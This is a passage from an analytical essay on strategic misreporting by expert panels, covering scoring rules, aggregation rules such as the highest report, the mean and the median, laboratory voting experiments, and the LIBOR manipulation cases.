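| Size of bias | Interprets one adviser | Interprets two opposed advisers | Acts on the highest report |
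|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

With only one adviser, acting on the report as it stands is better than interpreting it if the bias is below about a third of the scale. With a larger bias, a decision maker committed to acting on the report does worse than one who never asked for advice. With two advisers biased in opposite directions, interpretation is better at every level in the table, but it relies on both advisers knowing the truth and on the decision maker knowing their biases. The highest-report rule requires no knowledge of anyone's bias, but its error depends on the most biased member of the panel. Adding one adviser with an upward bias of 0.50 to a panel of moderates raises the error to 0.41, whereas a decision maker who interprets advice can ignore that adviser.

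In a yes-or-no decision, commitment loses the advantage it had with a single adviser. The expert described earlier wants to stop the project if the risk exceeds about 9 per cent, instead of the official 20. Under the highest-report rule, this expert reports 21 per cent whenever their honest estimate is above 9. A decision maker who knows about the disagreement therefore takes any report above 20 to mean only that the expert's honest estimate is above 9.

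Whether the decision maker should heed a warning depends on which estimates were plausible beforehand. If the expert's honest estimate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 per cent, the average risk given a warning is about 25 per cent, and the decision maker should stop the project, as under the worst-case rule. If the range was only 0 to 25 per cent, the average risk given a warning is about 17 per cent, and the decision maker should go ahead. Averaged over all cases in that second range, and using the official loss of 80, the project is worth 7.5 to a decision maker who ignores warnings and 5.6 to one committed to obeying them. Knowing the expert's honest estimates would raise the value to 8. This is 0.5 more than the value of ignoring warnings, because a decision maker who expects exaggeration goes ahead even when the expert really believes the risk is above 20 per cent.

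## Theory: whether paying for accuracy removes the incentive

Most of the experts described so far could misreport for nothing. A decision maker could put a price on misreporting by paying experts for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster who cares only about the payment does best by reporting the honest estimate. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which dates from 1950. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give it in this form:

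score = 1 − (r − x)²

Here r is the report, and x is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An expert with honest estimate b expects to lose (1 − r)² with probability b and r² with probability 1 − b. The expected loss is therefore

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

The expert can't change b(1 − b), which reflects how uncertain the harm is. Reporting r adds (r − b)², which is zero only if the report is honest.

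### What a false alarm costs

Suppose the decision maker pays each of the five experts 1,000 dollars times the score and, for now, that everyone eventually learns whether the project would have caused the harm. The expert whose estimate is 10 per cent, and who wants the project stopped, expects 910 dollars from reporting honestly and 900 from reporting 20 per cent. Under the highest-report rule, any report above 20 per cent stops the project, so this expert can stop it by giving up little more than 10 dollars in expected pay.

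| Rule | Report the expert must exceed | Expected cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest report | 20% | 10 |
| Half highest report, half mean | 29.3% | 37 |
| Average of highest and lowest | 39% | 84 |
| Mean | 76% | 436 |

The expert has to move their report 6.6 times as far under the mean as under the highest-report rule. The cost rises with the square of the distance, so exaggerating costs 44 times as much under the mean as under this worst-case rule.

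The decision maker could pay more. If stopping the project were worth 5,000 dollars to the expert, deterrence would take about 11,500 dollars per point of the score under the mean, but 500,000 under the highest-report rule. Even that would not deter an expert whose true estimate is 19 per cent, who has to add only one percentage point, which costs ten cents at the original rate. The decision maker loses less by dropping the project in that case, though, because its expected result is only 1, compared with 10 when the true estimate is 10 per cent.

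In graded decisions, an expert always gains from some exaggeration, because the first small step away from the truth reduces the expected payment for accuracy by almost nothing. Suppose the expert whose true estimate is 15 per cent would pay a dollar for each percentage point added to the panel figure. This expert's report already sets that figure under the highest-report rule. If the payment for accuracy is 1,000 dollars per point of the score, the expert's best report under that rule is 20 per cent. Under the mean it is 16 per cent, since each percentage point added to the report raises the panel figure by only a fifth of a percentage point.

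The quadratic score also penalizes errors about rare risks only slightly. A shuttle manager who believed the engineers' 1 in 100 but reported 1 in 100,000 would have expected to lose ten cents. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened, is much stricter. With the same multiplier of 1,000 dollars, the manager would have expected to lose about 59 dollars. But an expert who reports a probability of zero for an event that then happens would owe an infinite amount, which nobody could collect.

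### Alarms that nobody can check

When a project is stopped, no one learns whether the warning was right, so the decision maker can't score the report that stopped it. The decision maker could instead pay a flat fee whenever the project stops. Even experts with no stake in the project then care about the size of the fee if their reports decide whether it goes ahead.

With a fee of 950 dollars, an expert who believes 10 per cent would raise a false alarm, because an honest report has an expected payment of only 910. With a fee of 700, an expert who believes 25 per cent would report 20 to keep the project going, because that report has an expected payment of 810. The right fee is 840 dollars, the expected payment for an honest report of exactly 20 per cent. No disinterested expert then gains by reporting on the wrong side of the threshold. This fee also makes a false alarm more expensive, since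 the expert who believes 10 per cent gives up 910 dollars for 840, a loss of 70 instead of 10. But every report above 20 earns the same 840, so an expert who believes 25 per cent loses nothing by reporting 90.

The problem is worse when every option is uncertain. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The company pays experts for improving on the previous forecast, but it can score only forecasts for the option it chooses. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but puts solar at one third.

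If this expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the report hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of two-fifths. The expert has no stake in either technology and lies only because the company pays for accuracy.

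Chen and colleagues credit this insight to Othman and Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that a decision maker who always picks a definite option can't give a single expert a strict incentive to be honest, meaning that the honest report pays more than any other. Chen and colleagues extend the result to markets with many experts, where strict incentives require the decision maker to choose every option with some probability, whatever the forecasts. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about an option that the decision maker will never choose would earn the same for any given report, so the honest report couldn't be the best-paid one for both.

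Choosing at random solves the incentive problem. The decision maker divides the score by the probability of the option chosen, so less likely choices count for more. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

This remedy is hard to accept for a catastrophic risk. Suppose a panel puts the chance of disaster at 40 per cent, and the regulator lets such projects proceed at random one time in a hundred. Each decision then carries a 0.4 per cent chance of disaster, solely to keep the experts honest. The regulator could cut the chance of proceeding to one in a million, but would then have to multiply the payments by a million, so 1,000 dollars per point would become a billion. Chen and colleagues note that experts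 need only believe that the decision maker will choose and pay in this way. But they seem unlikely to believe that a regulator would let a project with a 40 per cent chance of disaster proceed because of a random draw.

Two proposals avoid randomization, but each has a drawback. Chen and colleagues propose asking one expert to recommend an option instead of forecasting the results of each. A decision maker who wants the highest expected result could then always follow the advice and pay the expert a share of the result, but would learn no probabilities. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of related quantities that people can observe whatever the decision. For example, a regulator might score forecasts of how often a valve fails in bench tests, but this helps only if the tests reveal something about the disaster.

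In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), experts report at the same time, so none of them knows what the others will report or which decision will follow. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty can replace a random draw. A worst-case rule removes it for anyone whose estimate is high enough to stop the project. An expert who reports 21 per cent knows that the project will stop and that nobody will ever score the report.

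### Experts with a stake in the decision

The experts in Chen and colleagues' model don't care which option the decision maker chooses. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who do. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if she rents it. The mayor can restore honesty by paying the forecaster according to a proper scoring rule and subtracting the value of the kickback whenever she rents the hall, because the forecaster then gains nothing from the rental.

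Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule for such an expert is an ordinary proper score minus the expert's own gain from the decision. The mayor has to know how much the forecaster gains from each decision, but she can keep her threshold secret as long as she promises to deduct the gain for whichever decision she makes.

Boutilier's model assumes that the outcome is visible whatever the decision, as it is with the weather. Experts on a catastrophic risk may have a stake in the decision and also be estimating an outcome that nobody will see. In the five-expert example, the decision maker could still combine the two remedies. If stopping the project is worth 100 dollars to an expert, the flat fee for a stopped project should be 740 dollars instead of 840.

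If the decision maker misjudges the expert's stake, the expert again has an incentive to misreport, either upward or downward. If stopping the project is really worth 200 dollars to the expert, a false alarm is worth 740 + 200 = 940 dollars, more than the 910 for an honest report of 10 per cent. An expert who has no stake and believes 25 per cent does better to report 20 per cent, with an expected payment of 810 dollars, than to report honestly and receive 740. Asking experts about their stake may not help, because those who want the project stopped would rather the decision maker thought they had none.

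Boutilier shows that the damage is limited if the decision maker knows each possible gain to within δ dollars and errs consistently, for example by always using the lowest plausible figure. No expert can then gain more than δ dollars by misreporting. Experts are most tempted to misreport near the threshold, where the wrong decision costs the decision maker least. A payment formula that penalizes misreports most heavily there reduces the damage further, as the flat fee of 840 dollars did.

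Concealing the threshold also helps when misreporting lowers the expert's pay. Suppose the outcome is always visible, the decision maker pays for accuracy without any deduction, and stopping the project is worth 100 dollars to an expert whose honest estimate is 10 per cent. If the expert knows that the threshold is 20, exaggerating gains about 90 dollars under the highest-report rule. If the expert knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 55, the best report is 22.5 and the expected gain is about 3 dollars. This fits Boutilier's conclusion that secrecy reduces the incentive without removing it. If exaggeration doesn't lower the expert's pay, secrecy may lead to higher reports.

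Experts can also decline to take part. To guarantee that they take part, whatever they expect to happen without their advice, the decision maker may have to offer them as much as the decision could be worth to them. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts whose interests in the decision are small or close to the decision maker's, or employees whose managers can require a forecast. If an expert fears for a neighbouring town, there may be no sensible amount to deduct from the payment, and paying experts less when their warnings succeed could look like fining them for giving a warning.

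### Prizes and reputations

Few organizations outside laboratories pay forecasters according to their scores. Most rank them and reward the best, which can encourage exaggeration even among people who don't care about the decision. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who earn a proper score but also want to beat a rival. They find that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one.

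Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80 per cent chance and another who believes it has a 90 per cent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins the prize only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If the first reports 91 per cent instead, the first wins if the event happens, which has an 80 per cent chance by the same belief. At 1,000 dollars per point, this misreport would cost only about 12 dollars in expected score, but it would quadruple the forecaster's perceived chance of winning the prize.

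When a harm is unlikely, the same reasoning favours understatement. If two forecasters put the risk at 10 and 20 per cent, the second can raise their chance of winning from 20 to 80 per cent by reporting less than 10. In a crowded contest, overstatement can improve a forecaster's chances instead. Suppose twenty rivals all report zero and the organizer breaks ties by lot. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of winning by also reporting zero, but a 10 per cent chance by being the only one to predict the harm.

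Some contestants reason this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on the data-science platform Kaggle, told the organizers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better forecasts bring a higher chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is a half plus half the difference between their scores. In the example, the forecaster whose honest estimate is 80 per cent has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning by reporting it and a 49.9 per cent chance by reporting 91 per cent. Honesty is now slightly the better strategy, but the better forecaster wins only slightly more than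 half the time. Holding a separate lottery for each of many independent events, and giving the prize to whoever wins most often, solves this second problem, but a panel assessing a single catastrophe can't do this because it has only one event.

Exaggeration in contests doesn't always harm the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that better methods of combining forecasts outperform the simple average and can benefit from honest reports.

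In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, Carvalho and Larson (2012) cite earlier work by Friedman to suggest that experts with a reputation to protect may stay near the likely consensus. Those with a reputation to build may overstate the chances of outcomes they expect the consensus to underrate.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 paper explains why forecasters move their forecasts towards the consensus. Suppose everyone expects 100 equipment failures next year, and one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 120. If the shared expectation and the private evidence are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 110. A public that assumes honesty would infer from a forecast of 110 that the private evidence pointed to 120. But the forecaster expects about 110 failures, and would look best informed if the public thought the evidence had pointed to 110. A forecast of 105 would give that impression.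 Once the public understands this motive, it no longer takes the forecasts literally, and forecasters can convey only vague information, as in the cheap-talk models.

### Paying for agreement with other forecasters

When nobody will observe the outcome, a decision maker can still compare forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and pay them for predicting the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to look for the truth, their best guess about its median should be close to their own best guess about the event. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose the method for dangers too extreme or distant to score in the usual way.

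When forecasters are rewarded for giving the same answer, honesty is one equilibrium among several. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and expects such work to lead to the same answer, only the last equilibrium remains.

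Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten short-term quantities such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on actual accuracy, another on closeness to a panel of elite forecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. Their median scores on a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring and better than no incentive, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered the participants' whole range of uncertainty. But the elite panel was competing on actual accuracy. The experiment shows that people can usefully predict a group that has a reason to find the truth, which is easier than predicting one when neither group will ever learn the answer.

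A second study came closer to that case. In August 2020, two teams of elite forecasters estimated US deaths from Covid-19 under thirteen possible policies. The teams couldn't communicate but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their death forecasts were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and deaths had exceeded that by more than 200,000 before the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15 per cent on average.

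On a divided panel, reciprocal scoring can also penalize sincere outliers. Suppose an expert believes the probability is 15 per cent but expects the other group's median to be 5 per cent. At 1,000 dollars per point, the expert expects to lose 10 dollars by reporting 15 per cent instead of 5 per cent. This is a poor way to treat someone who recognizes a danger early. Karger and colleagues answer that little information stays private when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But this doesn't protect an expert who reads the same documents and draws a different conclusion.

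Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers and skip the work. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring the forecasters' reasoning, and comparing each team with more than one other. These precautions don't help if the experts share a stake and expect each other to act on it. If everyone on both teams reports 1.8 times their honest estimate, like the panel in the earlier median example, the two medians still match without any agreement between the experts.

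## Experiments: do people exaggerate when the rule rewards it?

The theory describes people who notice and use every opportunity to misreport. To test whether real people do this, economists assign each participant a target, such as 14 on a scale from 0 to 20, and pay them more the closer the group's figure comes to it. The participants aren't estimating any fact, so a sincere report is one that equals the assigned target. Because the researchers chose the targets, they can tell when someone misreports, which observers of a real panel can't do.

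### Averaging numbers on a line

Theoretical models disagree about how much people will misreport their preferences when votes are averaged. *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) tested this by assigning participants preferences and having them vote on the quantity of a public good, which was set at the average vote. Participants didn't misreport much, and the results fell between what sincere and fully strategic voting would have produced.

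De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with 168 students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, reported in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*. In sessions of 21, each student had a target and chose a number from 0 to 20. The result was the average of the choices, and each student earned 20 points minus the distance between the result and their target. There were 25 rounds, and students earned an average of 13 euros for about 45 minutes. The instructions didn't mention voting or parties. In half the sessions, the students knew that each whole number from 0 to 20 was the target of exactly one person. In the other half, several students could have the same target, and nobody knew the exact distribution.

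In equilibrium, students with targets below 10 choose 0, those with targets above 10 choose 20, and a student with a target of 10 chooses 10. The reward for exaggerating is small, because a student with a target of 5 who chooses 0 instead of 5 lowers the average by 5/21, or about a quarter of a point.

De Sinopoli and colleagues left out students whose targets were 0, 10 or 20, because their sincere and strategic choices are the same. Among the rest, in the sessions where students knew the distribution of targets, 44 per cent of choices were at the predicted end of the scale and 9 per cent equalled the student's own target. Random choice would put about 5 per cent in each category. A third of the students never chose their own target. Knowing the distribution did not significantly change the overall share of strategic choices.

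Nearly half the choices were neither sincere nor fully strategic, and more than a third still fitted neither description after allowing for errors of one point. Some were probably mistakes. In the first five rounds, the students also guessed the average of the others' choices, and many who expected it to be about 10 still chose the middle of the scale, or even the end furthest from their own target. An extreme report can therefore come from confusion as well as strategy.

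Students with targets near the ends of the scale were the most likely to exaggerate fully. They did so in 58 per cent of cases when their target was within three points of an end, but in only 23 per cent when it was within two points of the centre. Based on the money alone, we would expect the opposite, because choosing 0 instead of the target moves the average by 0.43 points for a student at 9 but by only 0.05 for a student at 1. De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to vote for the result they expect, which costs them less near the centre. A student at 9 also has to be fairly sure that the average will end up above 9 before choosing 0, while a student at 1 hardly has to think about it. The measure overstates the difference, because a student at 1 needs to move only one point to count as strategic.

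The students learned to exaggerate as they played. In the first five rounds they received no feedback, and only about a quarter of their choices were strategic. They then played three blocks of five rounds in which each student kept the same target and saw the result after each round. The table gives the share of strategic choices in the sessions where students didn't know the distribution of targets.

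| Block | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 51% |
| Second | 39% | 60% |
| Third | 46% | 58% |

The share fell again at the start of the second and third blocks, when students received new targets, so part of what they had learned applied only to their old position. Students who had taken a course in game theory were more likely to exaggerate. Members of a standing committee that votes every month get the kind of repeated practice that the students had, but members of an expert panel that meets once, about a danger that may never occur, do not.

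Exaggeration did no visible harm in this experiment because the targets were spread evenly around 10. The average would have been 10 whether everyone had reported sincerely or chosen the predicted end of the scale. On a panel assessing a rare risk, the exaggerations wouldn't cancel out. In the earlier panel of five, if the others are honest, the expert at 15 per cent can bring the mean to exactly 15 by reporting 56. If the expert reports the top of the scale, as many of the Milan students did, the mean is 23.8, which is more than the expert wanted and enough to stop the project.

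### Five people and three projects

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, compared two rules for dividing a budget. They put 120 people, mainly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in fixed groups of five. Each group had to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Half the groups used the mean. The other half used a *normalized median*, which takes the median for each project and then scales the three figures so that they add up to 100. This scaling lets some participants manipulate the result.

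A participant's pay in each round depended on d, the total difference between the result and the participant's target, summed over the three projects:

pay in euro cents = 10 + 760 / (4 + d)

An exact match paid 2 euros, a total difference of 4 paid 1.05 euros, and a difference of 20 paid 42 cents. Each group played eight rounds with each of three sets of targets. Participants knew only their own target in five of those rounds and everyone's targets in the other three. The table shows one of the sets, with the simplest equilibrium under each rule.

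| Participant | Target | Report under the mean | Report under the normalized median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20, 60 | 0, 0, 100 | 35, 35, 30 |
| 2 | 10, 65, 25 | 0, 100, 0 | 10, 65, 25 |
| 3 | 10, 8, 82 | 0, 0, 100 | 10, 8, 82 |
| 4 | 70, 10, 20 | 100, 0, 0 | 70, 10, 20 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 85 | 0, 0, 100 | 5, 10, 85 |
| Result | | 20, 20, 60 | 20, 20, 60 |

Under the mean, everyone in this set does best to put all the money on the project they already favour most. Participants quickly found this kind of strategy. Excluding the one role in which sincerity was the best strategy, only 6 per cent of reports under the mean were sincere. When participants didn't know each other's targets, the share of sincere reports fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth. About 36 per cent of reports matched the equilibrium exactly, and 49 per cent came close to it. Equilibrium play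 was more common when participants knew each other's targets.

Participants exaggerated even though some of them had almost nothing to gain. If the other four in this set are sincere, participant 5 earns 21.7 cents by being sincere and 22.8 cents by putting everything on the third project. A difference of about one cent can hardly be the only reason they exaggerated. Some participants may have thought the point of the game was to pull the average their way.

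Exaggeration was much rarer when the best strategy was harder to see. In another set of targets, all five participants wanted most of the money to go to the third project, and one of them wanted a split of 30, 15 and 55. In equilibrium, this participant must put all 100 on the first project, because that project receives only 20 and the third already receives more than the participant wants. Only 11 per cent of reports in this set matched the equilibrium, while 28 per cent were the best response to the other participants' reports in the previous round. Puppe and Rollmann conclude that many people behave strategically even when they can't work out the full equilibrium. They cite earlier experiments on a single number, including one on trimmed means by Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, as further evidence that people vote for extremes when the best strategy is easy to find.

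Under the normalized median, participant 1 could gain much more by misreporting. If everyone in the set shown is sincere, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75, and participant 1 earns 32 cents. If participant 1 instead reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60, and participant 1 earns 2 euros. But this strategy means requesting only half of what they want for their favourite project, and no participant in that position found it. It would not always have worked, because the other four were rarely all sincere.

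A rule's resistance to manipulation therefore depends on how obvious the manipulation is to the expert, as well as on whether it is possible. The mean is a poor rule for a single probability by this standard, because an expert who thinks the average is too low can just report a higher number. Manipulating a set of linked estimates through a median, as the engineer did by calling the containment safer than he or she believed, takes much more calculation, although a professional with weeks to prepare might manage it.

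### Better results from a rule that people did not follow

Puppe and Rollmann chose the targets so that both rules would give the same result if everyone played the simplest equilibrium. In practice, the normalized median did better.

| | Mean, others' targets unknown | Mean, targets known | Median, others' targets unknown | Median, targets known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay per round (cents) | 32.8 | 34.2 | 36.8 | 43.4 |
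| Efficient results | 73% | 65% | 69% | 89% |

A result is efficient if no other division of the money would make one participant better off without making another worse off. The difference in pay was statistically significant whether or not participants knew each other's targets, but the difference in efficiency was significant only when they did.

The mean may have done worse because every mistake changes it. Suppose the other four participants in the set shown play their equilibrium reports, but participant 4 sincerely reports 70, 10 and 20. The result moves to 14, 22 and 64, and participant 1's pay falls from 2 euros to 58 cents. Participant 4 loses less than a cent, so has little reason to correct the report. Under a median, many mistaken reports don't change the result. Puppe and Rollmann warn that the size of the median's advantage depends on the targets and the payment formula, so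 their result doesn't show that a median is always better.

The median did better even though few people reported sincerely. Sincerity was part of the equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles across the four sets of targets, but only 19 per cent of reports under the normalized median were sincere. De Sinopoli and colleagues found much the same when they ran their experiment with a plain median and 84 more students. Of these students' choices, 20 per cent were sincere, about twice the share under the mean, and sincerity did not increase with experience.

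Most of the misreports under the median did not harm the people who made them. In the set where everyone favours the third project, the medians are 20, 20 and 60. A participant whose target is 10, 20 and 70 can report 0, 20 and 80 without changing the medians. About 60 per cent of reports under the normalized median were as good for the participant as any other report, assuming the rest of the group was sincere. Participants were more often sincere when their own report decided the outcome. When everyone knew the targets, 42 per cent of those in the deciding position were sincere, compared with 19 per cent of the others. According to Puppe and Rollmann, Block's 2014 doctoral thesis found the same pattern in votes on a single number. Some of the Karlsruhe participants wrote afterwards that they had misreported to irritate the others.

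The theorem that nobody can gain by misreporting to a median is consistent with all this, because it doesn't imply that misreporting hurts the person who does it. The median report may then be a good guide to what the panel wants even if the individual reports are not. This matters if the decision maker also looks at the range, as Morgan recommends. An expert who knows that the median will decide might report 40 instead of 15 without much thought. A minister who then acts on the 40 is applying a worst-case rule to a number that the expert gave under a median rule.

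### Students dividing real money

In the laboratory experiments, researchers assigned people their targets. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, instead let students vote on something they might care about. In July 2017 they emailed 510 people from a pool of experimental subjects in Karlsruhe, divided them into 30 groups of 17, and asked each group to split a donation of 100 euros between a bicycle workshop and a garden on campus. Half the groups used the mean and half the median. The voters received no payment.

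Only 140 people voted, 74 under the mean and 66 under the median. Puppe and Rollmann mainly wanted to see whether more people would vote under the mean, where every vote affects the result, but turnout did not differ significantly. They also expected the votes to be more spread out under the mean, since the theory predicts that nearly everyone will vote for 0 or 100 under that rule. Neither the votes nor their spread differed significantly between the rules. About a fifth of all voters gave one project everything or all but one euro. Puppe and Rollmann conclude that strategic voting is much less common in the field than in the laboratory.

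Lack of influence doesn't explain this. The average group had fewer than five voters, so one person could move the mean by more than 20 euros. Voters expected about nine people to take part, and even then each could have moved the mean by about 11 euros.

Puppe and Rollmann couldn't observe what the voters wanted, so they asked them. Five people under the mean rule and six under the median rule said they had voted for something other than their preferred split. One of them wanted the workshop to get 85 euros, expected the group to give it 51, and voted for 100. This was the best vote given those expectations, and another voter under the mean rule made a similar calculation correctly. A third thought an equal split would be best for the community but voted to give the workshop 80 euros, since he would probably never use the garden. It is hard to say which of his two figures was sincere. Experts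 asked for a judgment in the public interest may be in a similar position when the decision affects their own town or employer.

The contrast with the laboratory is real but may be smaller than it looks. The campus voters voted only once, without feedback, and might have exaggerated more if the vote had been repeated. In Milan, only about a quarter of choices were strategic before feedback began, and in the Karlsruhe laboratory sincere reports under the mean were nine times as common in the first round as in the fifth. The campus sample was also so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference between, say, 20 per cent extreme votes under the median and 30 per cent under the mean. Voters who had exaggerated might also have been reluctant to say so, even in an anonymous questionnaire.

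But the campus voters, unlike the laboratory participants, were also not paid more when the result came closer to their target. Someone who likes both projects may be content with whatever the group decides, and few people will bother to exaggerate under any rule if they don't care much about the outcome. Experts who care strongly about a danger are probably more like the laboratory participants in this respect.

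### When a single report can decide

None of these experiments let the highest report decide, so they test worst-case rules only indirectly. The closest to a veto is the unanimity rule in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, under which many subjects voted against their own evidence. That supports the idea that people consider when their vote matters, but it isn't evidence that an expert with a stake will overstate a risk to block a project.

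The experiments on averages and medians suggest that people would probably find the winning strategy under a worst-case rule if the decision were yes or no and they knew the threshold. The expert whose real estimate is 10 per cent and who wants the project stopped only has to report 21. This is simpler than anything the Karlsruhe participants had to work out, and they exaggerated readily when the right direction was obvious. But neither laboratory experiment had a threshold. In both, the result could fall anywhere on a scale, and overshooting one's target cost money.

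Second, a worst-case rule would be very sensitive to reports that make no strategic sense. Even when participants under the normalized median knew all the targets, about a third of their reports were not the best available to them, assuming that the others were sincere. Many such mistakes have little effect on a median. Suppose that each member of a panel of five has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving a figure higher than any honest estimate on the panel, whether by mistake or to annoy a colleague. The panel figure then has a 41 per cent chance of exceeding every honest estimate under the highest-report rule, but less than a 1 per cent chance under the median, because three people would have to do it at once. A decision maker who uses the highest report might therefore get inflated figures even when nobody on the panel is trying to influence the decision.

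### From students to professionals

A student who has the target 14 and reports 20 misreports a number that means nothing outside the experiment, whereas an expert who believes the probability of harm is 10 per cent and reports 21 misrepresents a professional judgment about people's safety. De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that some participants may regard strategic voting as a kind of lying, which might explain why women in their experiment did less of it than men. If so, experts might be even more reluctant, because they would be lying about facts. The instructions in Milan did not mention voting, which probably made misreporting feel more like a move in a game.

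The participants were also anonymous, so nobody had to explain a report of 100. In the Karlsruhe laboratory, they saw only the group's result after each round, not one another's reports. On most expert panels, colleagues can ask a member to defend an unusual figure, and a weak defence may damage the member's reputation. This should discourage large exaggerations more than small ones.

For other reasons, professionals may exaggerate more than participants in experiments. They may know their colleagues' views from years of meetings, and in Karlsruhe such knowledge made strategic reports more common when reports were averaged. Some serve on the same committee for years and can learn what works. An expert who thinks a decision will lead to deaths, or who works for the company seeking approval, also has far more at stake than a participant playing for a few cents a round.

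The elite forecasters in Karger and colleagues' study of Covid-19 policies are a closer comparison because they reported real beliefs about real deaths. Some admitted misreporting, but only by modest amounts. However, they had no stated interest in which policy the government chose.

Another limitation of these experiments is that the researcher assigns the target, so participants only have to decide how to reach it. A toxicologist who believes the figure is 5 per cent must first decide whether it is acceptable to want the panel to settle on 12. The experiments show that many people will exaggerate to reach a target once they have one, but not how many experts have a target that differs from their honest estimate, or how large the difference usually is.

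## Records of working panels

Experts on working panels, unlike participants in experiments, have real stakes and professional judgments to defend. Researchers cannot observe these experts' honest estimates, so they need a substitute, such as the scores other judges gave the same performance. They then have to determine whether any difference between an expert's score and the substitute comes from strategy, sincere preference or error.

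### Banks that set their own benchmark

LIBOR, which set the interest on a vast number of loans and derivatives, was a trimmed mean of banks' estimates of what they would pay to borrow. Rausser and colleagues point out that contributors to such benchmarks usually have a stake in the result.

Trimming reduced the influence of extreme submissions without removing it. Suppose sixteen banks submit 5.01, 5.02 and so on up to 5.16 per cent, and the administrator drops the four highest and four lowest and averages the rest, giving a benchmark of 5.085. If the bank at 5.05 submits 5.20 instead, the administrator drops that figure, but 5.13 now counts and 5.05 no longer does, so the benchmark rises to 5.095. On derivatives worth 10 billion dollars, that rise of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth 250,000 dollars over three months.

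The evidence of intent is unusually direct. Rausser and colleagues mention criminal and civil manipulation charges that led to huge settlements. When Barclays settled with American and British regulators in 2012, the regulators published messages in which its derivatives traders asked colleagues to submit higher or lower figures. The settlement also covered low submissions the bank made during the financial crisis to avoid looking weak, which is closer to the reputational motive than to strategic exaggeration.

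Even so, prosecutors had trouble proving that the figures were false. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because the prosecution had failed to show that the bank was unable to borrow at the rates it submitted. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, another former trader, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. A bank could honestly estimate a range of rates, and a submitter who chose the most profitable one was trying to influence the benchmark but was not necessarily reporting a rate the bank believed was false.

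*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) cites a study by Eisl and co-authors suggesting that an untrimmed LIBOR would have been easier to manipulate. But the researchers had to assume how the banks would have behaved without trimming, because they never observed it.

### Judges who score their compatriots

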